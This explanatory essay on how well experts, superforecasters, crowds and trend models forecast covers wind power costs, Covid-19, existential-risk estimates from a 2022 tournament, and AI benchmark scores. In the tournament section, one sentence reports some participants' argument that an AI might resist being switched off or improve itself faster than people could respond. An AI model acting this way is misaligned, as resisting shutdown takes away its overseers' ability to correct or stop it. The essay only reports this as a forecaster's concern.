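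In the magazine Resources, Cooke gives an example from an elicitation on food poisoning at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One test question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, while the average of the 48 experts' medians was 553. Pooling their distributions with equal weights gave a median of 286 and a 90 percent range of 1 to 4,769. Performance-based weights gave a median of 230 and a range of 60 to 350. Cooke picked this question to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how well the method usually works.

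### How a panel of five becomes a panel of two

An expert's weight is the product of two scores. The accuracy score measures how well the expert's ranges fit the true answers. Three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. If p₁ to p₄ are these promised shares and s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares over N test questions, analysts calculate

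2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance. It comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges.

In the made-up example below, five experts each answer 20 test questions. A well-calibrated expert should have two true values outside their 90 percent ranges. The example assumes that half of each expert's misses are above the range and half below.

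| Expert | True values outside the range | Accuracy score | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 52% |
| B | 4 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 39% |
| C | 6 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 8% |
| D | 8 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.6% |
| E | 12 | 0.000001 | 2.5 | Almost 0 |

Experts A and B together have 91 percent of the weight. Expert E gave the most informative ranges but has almost no influence. Informativeness scores vary little, and *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* calls even a twofold difference very noticeable. Accuracy scores can differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands, so they largely determine the weights.

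Analysts may also exclude experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff. In the World Health Organization study *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, analysts chose the cutoff by optimisation. A cutoff of 0.05 would remove D and E here. Cooke reports that about 75 percent of 530 experts in 49 studies would fail a test at that level, even though the questions came from their own fields.

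### Whether earned weights improve accuracy

Weighting by past performance makes sense only if some experts are consistently better at judging their own uncertainty. To test this, Cooke and his colleagues shuffled the answers among the experts in each of the 49 studies 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference between individuals. If the differences were all luck, the real best expert would have beaten 70 percent of the shuffled best experts in about 15 studies. That happened in 31, so the differences are very unlikely to be luck alone.

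The gain in accuracy from the weights was smaller. Across 580 test questions, the average of the experts' medians missed by more than twice the true value 112 times. The median of the equally weighted distributions did so 60 times, and the median with earned weights 48 times. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and pooling them, which needs no test questions. Cooke also used the same questions to set the weights and measure the errors, which favours the earned weights.

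A fairer test sets the weights on some questions and scores the forecasts on others. Eggstaff and colleagues did this for 62 studies, using every possible split of the test questions. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* presents their results as strong support for earned weights. But the commentary was written by researchers who had used Cooke's model, and the comparison used the model's own combined score. That score rewards narrow ranges as well as accurate ones, so a better score does not necessarily mean a best guess closer to the truth. Earned weights probably help on new questions, but the evidence that they greatly reduce error is weaker.

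### Leading wind experts and the rest of their field

The 2015 wind survey that Wiser and colleagues describe had far more participants than most elicitations, and it separated a small elite from the wider profession. The organisers invited 482 experts, including 42 "leading experts" whom they considered uniquely qualified and had picked with help from several prominent people outside the project. Of the 163 who replied, 22 were leading experts.

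The experts estimated the levelized cost of wind power, which is the lowest price per unit of electricity at which a project covers its costs and pays its investors the expected return. For each future year, they gave a low cost (10th percentile), a high cost (90th percentile) and a median. They gave the low and high costs first, because people who start with a best guess tend to keep their ranges too close to it. The organisers weighted everyone's answers equally and reported the median answer.

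In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) compared these forecasts with what happened over the next few years.

| Type of wind power | Leading experts' expected fall, 2014–2030 | Other experts' expected fall, 2014–2030 | Observed fall, 2014–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore | 27% | 24% | 28–36% |
| Offshore, fixed to the seabed | 35% | 29% | 28–49% |
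| Offshore, floating | 38% | 15% | Too few commercial projects |

The observed falls are given as ranges because published estimates differ. By 2019, onshore costs had already fallen further than either group expected them to fall by 2030. Offshore costs had fallen either about as far as the wider field expected by 2030 or much further, depending on the estimate. Both onshore and offshore costs had also fallen further by 2019 than the median expert had predicted in the low-cost case.

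The leading experts were slightly more accurate than the rest. Wiser and colleagues scored individual forecasts and found statistical evidence of this advantage only for offshore wind. For onshore wind, the more accurate experts tended to know about whole turbines or markets rather than single components, and about more than one region. The kind of organisation they worked for made no detectable difference to accuracy.

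The more accurate experts were also more optimistic and gave a wider gap between their low and median cost estimates. Since costs fell faster than almost everyone expected, any optimistic group would have scored well, whatever its reasons. The survey followed one industry for five years, so it provides little evidence that small elites forecast better in general. All its respondents worked on wind power, so it also doesn't compare insiders with outsiders. Nobody measured how closely the leading experts were connected.

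### Why nearly everyone was too pessimistic

The wind power experts were too pessimistic about the technology. Their stake in it doesn't explain the error, because a stake would more likely have made them too hopeful.

Some of the error wasn't the experts' fault. The organisers had told them to ignore changes in interest rates and the price of materials such as steel, and both changes helped lower costs. Adjusting for them narrows the gap for onshore wind by perhaps only 5 percent of the cost. Wiser and colleagues suggest that experts also underestimated the pressure from auctions, in which developers compete to supply power cheaply, and how fast turbines would grow. The experts had expected a typical European offshore turbine to grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 by 2030. By 2019, less than a third of the way through that period, it had reached 7 megawatts, nearly half of the expected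 growth.

The experts may also have shared sources. Wiser and colleagues mention groupthink as a risk in elicitations because specialists tend to rely on the same studies and people. The survey also gave the experts a default estimate of 2014 costs, which about 80 percent accepted. This may have anchored their forecasts, so in the 2020 follow-up the organisers made everyone estimate current costs themselves.

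The follow-up had 140 participants, 55 of them leading experts. This time the leading experts were only slightly more optimistic than the full sample, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The median participant expected costs to fall by 37 to 49 percent by 2050, depending on the type of wind power. These percentages were roughly similar to those from 2015 but applied to much lower starting costs, so the predicted costs for 2050 were 43 to 54 percent lower than those predicted five years earlier.

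### Trend lines as competitors

A forecaster who knows nothing about turbines can still extend the cost trend. A common method is Wright's law, under which the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time its total installed capacity doubles. With a learning rate of 15 percent, a cost of 100 falls to 85 after one doubling and about 72 after two. Under a version of Moore's law, the cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each year.

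Extrapolating past trends in wind power costs would not have beaten the experts' forecasts. Onshore costs had historically fallen by 10 to 20 percent with each doubling of capacity, and the experts' median forecast matched that rate. But between 2014 and 2019, costs fell by 35 to 46 percent per doubling, so extrapolation would have been about as wrong as the experts were. Offshore costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extrapolation would probably have pointed to a further rise. Knowing why that trend might end helped the experts correctly predict a fall, though they underestimated its size.

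Trend-based models did better than experts in a comparison across several energy technologies. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared elicited forecasts for six technologies with forecasts from models based on Wright's law or Moore's law. They checked forecasts starting in various past years against costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from an Italian climate research centre involved in the study, the models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods' median forecasts were too high for five of the six.

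The comparison covered only six technologies, and their costs are related because the same policies and market forces affected the whole energy sector. The forecasts also looked at most ten years ahead. The researchers therefore warn against concluding that models are better in most cases. The experts' narrow ranges may be the more general problem, since Meng and colleagues found that elicited forecasts for 2030 also usually had narrower ranges than the models' forecasts.

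A trend model has a clear advantage in setting ranges because analysts can measure how far the same rule missed in the past. An expert who forecasts one technology's cost once has no comparable record. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* used old data to compare five trend rules, which performed fairly similarly and had larger errors for more distant dates. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also used trend extrapolation as a baseline for forecasts about climate technology.

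Trend models need data, but a new technology may have hardly any. One solution is to ask experts about something they can judge better than future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed. The researchers then projected costs from the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings. When they tested the method on solar and onshore wind power, the projected ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with actual costs.

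### Covid-19 specialists and the public

The wind surveys had no lay participants, but *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared experts with the public. In April 2020, during the UK's first wave of Covid-19, the researchers asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public the same four questions about the epidemic's size and severity by the end of the year. Participants gave a best guess and then a range they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the true answer.

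| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Public whose range held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

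The experts' medians were closer to the outcome than the lay people's on every question. On average, an expert's ranges contained 1.8 of the four outcomes and a lay person's contained 0.5, whereas well-calibrated people would have averaged three. Numeracy explains only a little of the difference, since lay people in the top quarter on a numeracy test averaged 0.7.

Experts still outperformed the public when each group's answers were pooled. Recchia and colleagues combined the experts' ranges into one distribution and the numerate lay people's ranges into another, then scored how much probability each put far from the outcome. The experts' error score was 22 percent lower for deaths, 10 percent lower for infections, and 72 and 83 percent lower for the two fatality rates. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may simply have known the early published estimates of the fatality rates.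 The experts had a much smaller advantage on deaths and infections, which nobody could look up yet.

*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* found a similar pattern in a British survey from March 2020. Healthcare workers made better predictions than other people, but both groups underestimated the epidemic.

Recchia and colleagues used "expert" broadly. They recruited the experts through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians. Because the experts were a scattered group, the study shows the value of relevant knowledge but doesn't test the effect of close ties. All four questions concerned the same epidemic, and three of the four outcomes are themselves estimates. Participants gave their best guesses first, which may have made their ranges too narrow, but this applied to both groups.

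Narrower specialists could be just as overconfident. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes weekly surveys of American experts in infectious-disease modelling from February 2020. Recchia and colleagues report that in mid-March, 18 of these experts predicted how many US cases health authorities would have reported by 29 March. Their combined 80 percent range was 10,500 to 81,500. The actual number was 139,061, which was above the highest figure that 15 of the 18 had considered plausible.

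### Disease modellers and practised forecasters

The public is a weak competitor because most people have no practice at forecasting. In early May 2020, the organisers of the American surveys also collected Metaculus forecasts of US Covid-19 deaths that year. Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events.

| Group | Median forecast | 80 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Disease modellers | 256,000 | 118,000 to 1.2 million |
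| Metaculus forecasters | 197,000 | 120,000 to 460,000 |
| Outcome | 379,705 | |

The modellers' median was 33 percent too low and the Metaculus median 48 percent too low. Both ranges contained the outcome, but the Metaculus range was less than a third as wide. Each group did better on one measure, and with only one question to compare them, the result is close to a draw.

Other comparisons slightly favour the forecasters. Recchia and colleagues cite evidence that Metaculus forecasters outperformed experts in infectious-disease modelling on several Covid-19 questions. Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues. In that study, the forecasters' advantage was about 3 percent, so small that a different set of questions might reverse it.

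The company Good Judgment has a more impressive example. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Getting It Righter*, its superforecasters' median on 17 March 2020 implied about 2.5 million Covid-19 deaths worldwide by the end of March 2021. The outcome was about 2.8 million, which is close for a forecast made a year ahead. But the company chose the example, and its adviser said they had found no other public forecasts to compare with theirs.

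*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* found that experts also did about as well overall as a statistical model at predicting where the disease would spread. In four of the five months, the model was better at predicting which areas would pass the lowest threshold of cases. Both tended to predict too few cases.

Specialists can therefore forecast much better than the public and still do no better than a simple rule or a practised amateur. Experts needed to know roughly how deadly Covid-19 was to forecast it better than the public, but improving on a cost trend requires knowing when and how far costs will depart from it. The wind experts managed only part of this for offshore power. The experts' ranges were too narrow in both fields, so someone using an elicited forecast should treat outcomes outside the stated range as more likely than the experts say.

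## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Covid-19 comparisons between disease specialists and practised forecasters covered only a few questions about one epidemic. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, was much broader. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, recruited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. About half were superforecasters and half were domain experts. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants could earn money by persuading others as well as by forecasting accurately.

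### Who took part

The organisers wrote to people who worked on these risks in universities, companies and think tanks, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts used the applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger called the result a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project.

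One call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Reducing the risk of human extinction is one of its main causes. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters reported having attended an effective altruism meetup.

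A large minority of the experts therefore had some tie to one community, but attending a meetup is a crude measure of insularity. It counts someone who went once the same as someone whose friends and colleagues all belong to the movement, and it leaves out anyone who reads all the movement's literature but has never attended. The 42 percent also covers experts on every risk, so the share among the 30 or so AI experts could be higher or lower.

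The superforecasters also had a community. Hadshar, in an account of the AI results written with the institute, describes them as a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Karger recruited some of them through a forum where they decide what to work on next. The tournament can't isolate the effect of close ties, because the members of both groups were partly connected to one another and the groups also differed in subject knowledge and forecasting record.

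Self-selection may have narrowed the gap between the groups. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Recruiting through effective altruism probably widened the gap by bringing in experts who were more worried than their colleagues.

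### Four rounds and three kinds of reward

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth each team saw other teams' forecasts. Everyone estimated the main risks and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. Participants also explained their reasoning, and wrote more than five million words in all.

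The organisers set money aside to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030 on questions that would resolve within a few years. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

A bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate participants, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and they scored well if those predictions were close. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger and his colleagues found that people who had to predict superforecasters' answers forecast about as well as people who earned money for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. That experiment used short-run questions, so it doesn't show that the method works for questions about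 2100. The tournament's main risk figures are the participants' own forecasts, which earned them nothing directly.

### How far apart the groups were

The table shows the final median forecasts for AI, from Hadshar. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
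|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 is 200 times as high. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) used these forecasts to examine whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, and his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

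Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004 percent. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and Karger thinks this shared base rate explains the agreement. The past is a poorer guide to nuclear war, and the experts put the chance of extinction from it at 0.5 percent, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.07 percent. Participants who worried more about one risk also tended to worry more about the others. Karger says the data can't show whether they saw real connections between the risks or were just gloomier people.

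Different AI timelines explain only part of the gap. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent, so the ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six.

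Much of the argument was about what would happen once such systems existed. Participants with low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill almost everyone. One team noted that uncontacted tribes alone may number about ten thousand people, twice the threshold for extinction. Those with low estimates also expected governments to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Those with high estimates replied that people would hand over control because it was efficient, and that an AI might resist being switched off or improve itself faster than anyone could respond. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing these risks.

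The exact percentages deserve little trust. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent, between the medians of the two groups in the tournament. It then showed the same people the known probabilities of eight to ten events, some of them very rare, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability on the list. Such examples would probably change the tournament groups' estimates less, because superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and many experts already had firm views. Nobody had tested this when Karger described the survey in 2024.

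### Four months of argument

The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 fell from 6 percent before any discussion to 3 percent by the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent, slightly away from the experts' view. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger considers persuasion "largely a wash" and advises against putting much weight on this one narrowing.

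Some of the change in the experts' median forecast may have come from dropout rather than persuasion. A commenter under the institute's announcement gives the dropout rates as 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters. If five experts start at 1, 2, 6, 8 and 20 percent and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6 to 2 percent without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks the people who left would mostly have kept their views and that the final figures are representative, but their leaving could still have shifted the median.

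The lack of movement is surprising given the laboratory experiments, where contact reliably made people's answers more alike. But those participants were guessing quantities they had hardly thought about before, whereas many of the tournament's experts had thought about these risks for years and had chosen their careers partly because of them.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of soon being shown wrong. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, as this explanation predicts. Those participants also overestimated how worried others were. People who mostly talk to others who share their concern might make this mistake, but people in general tend to assume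 that others agree with them.

A less psychological explanation is that the discussion was poor. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and was of little use after a couple of weeks. He found that many superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Some of the exchanges impressed Karger, who read them as they happened, but others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

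Poor discussion can't fully explain why participants' views converged so little, because the Forecasting Research Institute later had a smaller group debate only AI for much longer, and their views converged almost as little.

The superforecaster's objection to Ord's estimates points to a real weakness in the expert figures. A reader of Hadshar's account noticed that the background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent, and that most came from people connected to effective altruism. If the experts started from those numbers, their median partly repeats what a few earlier writers thought. However, the superforecasters had the same list and gave much lower estimates. Either they were better at not being swayed by the list, or they gave too little weight to people who knew more than they did.

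### AI moved faster than either group expected

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

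| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition-style mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If each outcome is scored as a yes-or-no event that happened, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time, so both groups forecast poorly, though the experts did less badly. AI also did better than most participants expected in all four cases, and on such questions anyone who expects fast progress will score better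 than anyone who doesn't, whatever their reasons.

Forecasts of AI training costs followed the same pattern. Superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and AI experts about $65 million. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had probably already cost around $60 million, and Karger expected both forecasts to prove too low. Some of the expert forecasts in these comparisons come from very few people. On some questions about spending and computing power, so few AI experts answered that *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* groups them with other experts.

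### Climate technology moved more slowly

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

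The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better record on AI may come from knowing a fast-moving field more closely, as Karger had thought possible, or from a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI in these years. The climate results don't settle this, because the climate experts were different people from the AI experts, and people who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot of it.

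Even that tendency isn't universal, since the wind power experts in the 2015 survey were too pessimistic. Wind power was an established industry with falling costs, whereas direct air capture hardly existed in 2022. Experts may find it harder to judge when a new technology will take off than how an established one will develop, but two examples are too few to show this.

### A tie between the groups, and a good result for simple rules

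The groups of participants were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute measured accuracy in standard deviations, the typical spread of scores between individuals. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, similar to the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and this was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

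This is close to what Karger predicted in September 2024, when he expected muddled results, possibly with the experts ahead on AI. The tie also depends on the mix of subjects. Twice as many questions about AI benchmarks might have put the experts ahead, and more questions about climate technology might have favoured the superforecasters.

Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Similar rules had matched the social scientists' forecasts of societal trends.

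Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the right group did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, a gain more than five times the difference between the most and least accurate groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. On the AI questions, taking a median could not have made either group accurate, because most members erred in the same direction.

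### Why accuracy did not settle the argument about risk

The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge the long-run forecasts. For example, if the people who forecast 2024 best had also been the least worried about 2100, that would have been some reason to worry less.

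The organisers compared the thirds of participants most and least concerned about AI, and found surprisingly small differences in their shorter-run forecasts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also describes much more agreement about near-term AI than about its risks. If two people both expect an AI to score 70 percent on a test, its actual score can't show which of them is right about extinction. Karger compares the problem to telling a flat line from the beginning of an exponential curve.

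A person's view of the risk in 2100 also depends on beliefs that benchmarks do not test, such as how governments will respond and whether developers can make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such risks is slow and that good short-run proxies are hard to find.

The sample size and the noise in the accuracy scores also limit what the null result can show. With 169 participants and no true correlation, the measured correlation would fall between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95 percent of samples. A strong correlation between accuracy scores and beliefs about risk would therefore have been visible. But the scores are a noisy measure of skill, which weakens any correlation between skill and beliefs. Suppose that 30 percent of the variation in scores reflected lasting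 skill and the rest luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would then appear as 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

Luck probably played a large part, because results on the 38 questions are correlated. Someone who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics would tend to lose points on both the MATH and Olympiad questions. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make the 38 questions equivalent to about eight independent ones, and detecting a small difference in skill takes hundreds.

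The null result therefore doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging long-run risk. But it removes a popular argument for the lower estimates, that superforecasters must be right about extinction because they forecast better. In this tournament, they didn't forecast better than the experts. The experts' lead on AI benchmarks is an equally poor argument for the higher estimates, because predicting AI's capabilities is a different task from predicting whether it will kill people.

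Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict other people's forecasts, does not clearly show which group was more accurate. Participants who scored best gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 percent instead of 3 percent, though that top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters also scored better than the experts, but Hadshar explains that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Members of a close group who know one another's opinions would get this result whether or not those opinions were accurate. And if people assume that others think as they do, anyone with a low estimate will do well at predicting a large group whose estimates are low.

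### What the 2030 questions could add

More questions resolve in 2030, including ones on hydrogen costs, direct air capture, global temperature, US spending on computer research and the share of people in work in rich countries. The organisers can then check whether the people who forecast most accurately two or three years ahead are also the most accurate eight years ahead, and look again for a link between accuracy and beliefs about risk.

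Some of these questions separate the groups more clearly than the earlier ones. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. If he does, a reader who started out trusting both groups equally should put about 90 percent of that trust in the experts. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' share should rise only to about 52 percent, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would.

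If no catastrophe occurs, the catastrophe forecasts will be even less useful for judging which group is more accurate. The experts gave a 99.65 percent chance that AI would cause no catastrophe by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 99.99 percent. That outcome would therefore be evidence in favour of the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

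## Contests to predict AI benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with an agreed way of marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Earlier contests had also covered two of the benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, MATH and MMLU. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40 and 90 percent on MATH's high-school competition problems, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Guessing scores about 25 percent, and specialists answering in their own subjects would score about 90 percent.

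Benchmark scores make good forecasting questions because anyone can look up the current best score and, a year later, compare the forecasts with a single number. But Sarma and colleagues point out that models often approach the maximum score on a leading benchmark within two years of its release, so forecasters rarely build a long record on one test. Contests usually count the best score that anyone publishes, so forecasters must also guess what developers will test and report, not just what their models can do.

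A contest's results also depend on which scores its rules count. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3 percent on the MATH benchmark, when the best score without such help had recently been about 70 percent. Readers of one contest's results argued over whether the higher score should count.

### Steinhardt's first contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters were generalists on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The table shows their forecasts for June 2022.

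| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20 percent on MATH.

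Steinhardt would have done worse than the forecasters. He was surprised that they expected a model to pass 50 percent on MATH by 2025, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did. The outside forecasters therefore seem to have been less wrong than researchers in the field in 2021, but hardly any researchers had recorded forecasts, so the evidence is mostly Steinhardt's account.

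Low prizes, about $20 per question for each participant, might explain some of the error, as might Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record and an interest in AI. The team gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be higher than the one Google's model Minerva reached in 2022.

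Google published Minerva's score on the day the question closed. If it had waited a day, the best score would still have been about 7 percent, and the same forecast would have been too high. But the forecasts for later years were also far too low, so the timing doesn't excuse the forecasters. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters expected 31 percent by June 2024 and 52 percent by June 2025. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users about the end of 2024, and the answer was 94.8 percent.

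### An expert and a crowd do better

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. He and his research group spent an hour listing considerations, looking up past results, forecasting, discussing and revising, as he describes in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. The table compares his median forecasts with those on Metaculus and Hypermind in July 2022.

| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
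|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus | 74% | About 82% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Outcome, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt based his MATH forecast first on the trend in the best score, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month and at that pace would have reached 85 percent by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed 60 percent of the old pace and got 71 percent. He also added up the likely gains from particular improvements, such as training on more mathematical text, and again got about 71. After seeing that the Metaculus median was 74, he raised his forecast to 73, so his forecast and the crowd's don't count as two independent successes.

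MMLU shows more clearly how knowledge of the field can help. The best model had scored 67.5 percent overall but only 54.9 percent on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. Minerva scored 75 percent on those subjects. Combining the two models' strengths would add a third of the 20-point difference, or 6.7 points, and bring the overall score to 74.2 percent without any new techniques. Hypermind's median forecast was lower. But the Metaculus forecasters were about as accurate as Steinhardt, so forecasters didn't need to run a research group to do well, though some of those on Metaculus may have worked in AI.

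In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself, followed by the 2022 tournament's experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The ranking included his own forecasts and covered only two benchmarks. The tournament had asked about 2024 instead of 2023, so he judged its participants partly by how far their forecasts were from Metaculus's latest forecast, which rather favours Metaculus. However, the tournament's own results later also put its experts ahead of its superforecasters on both benchmarks.

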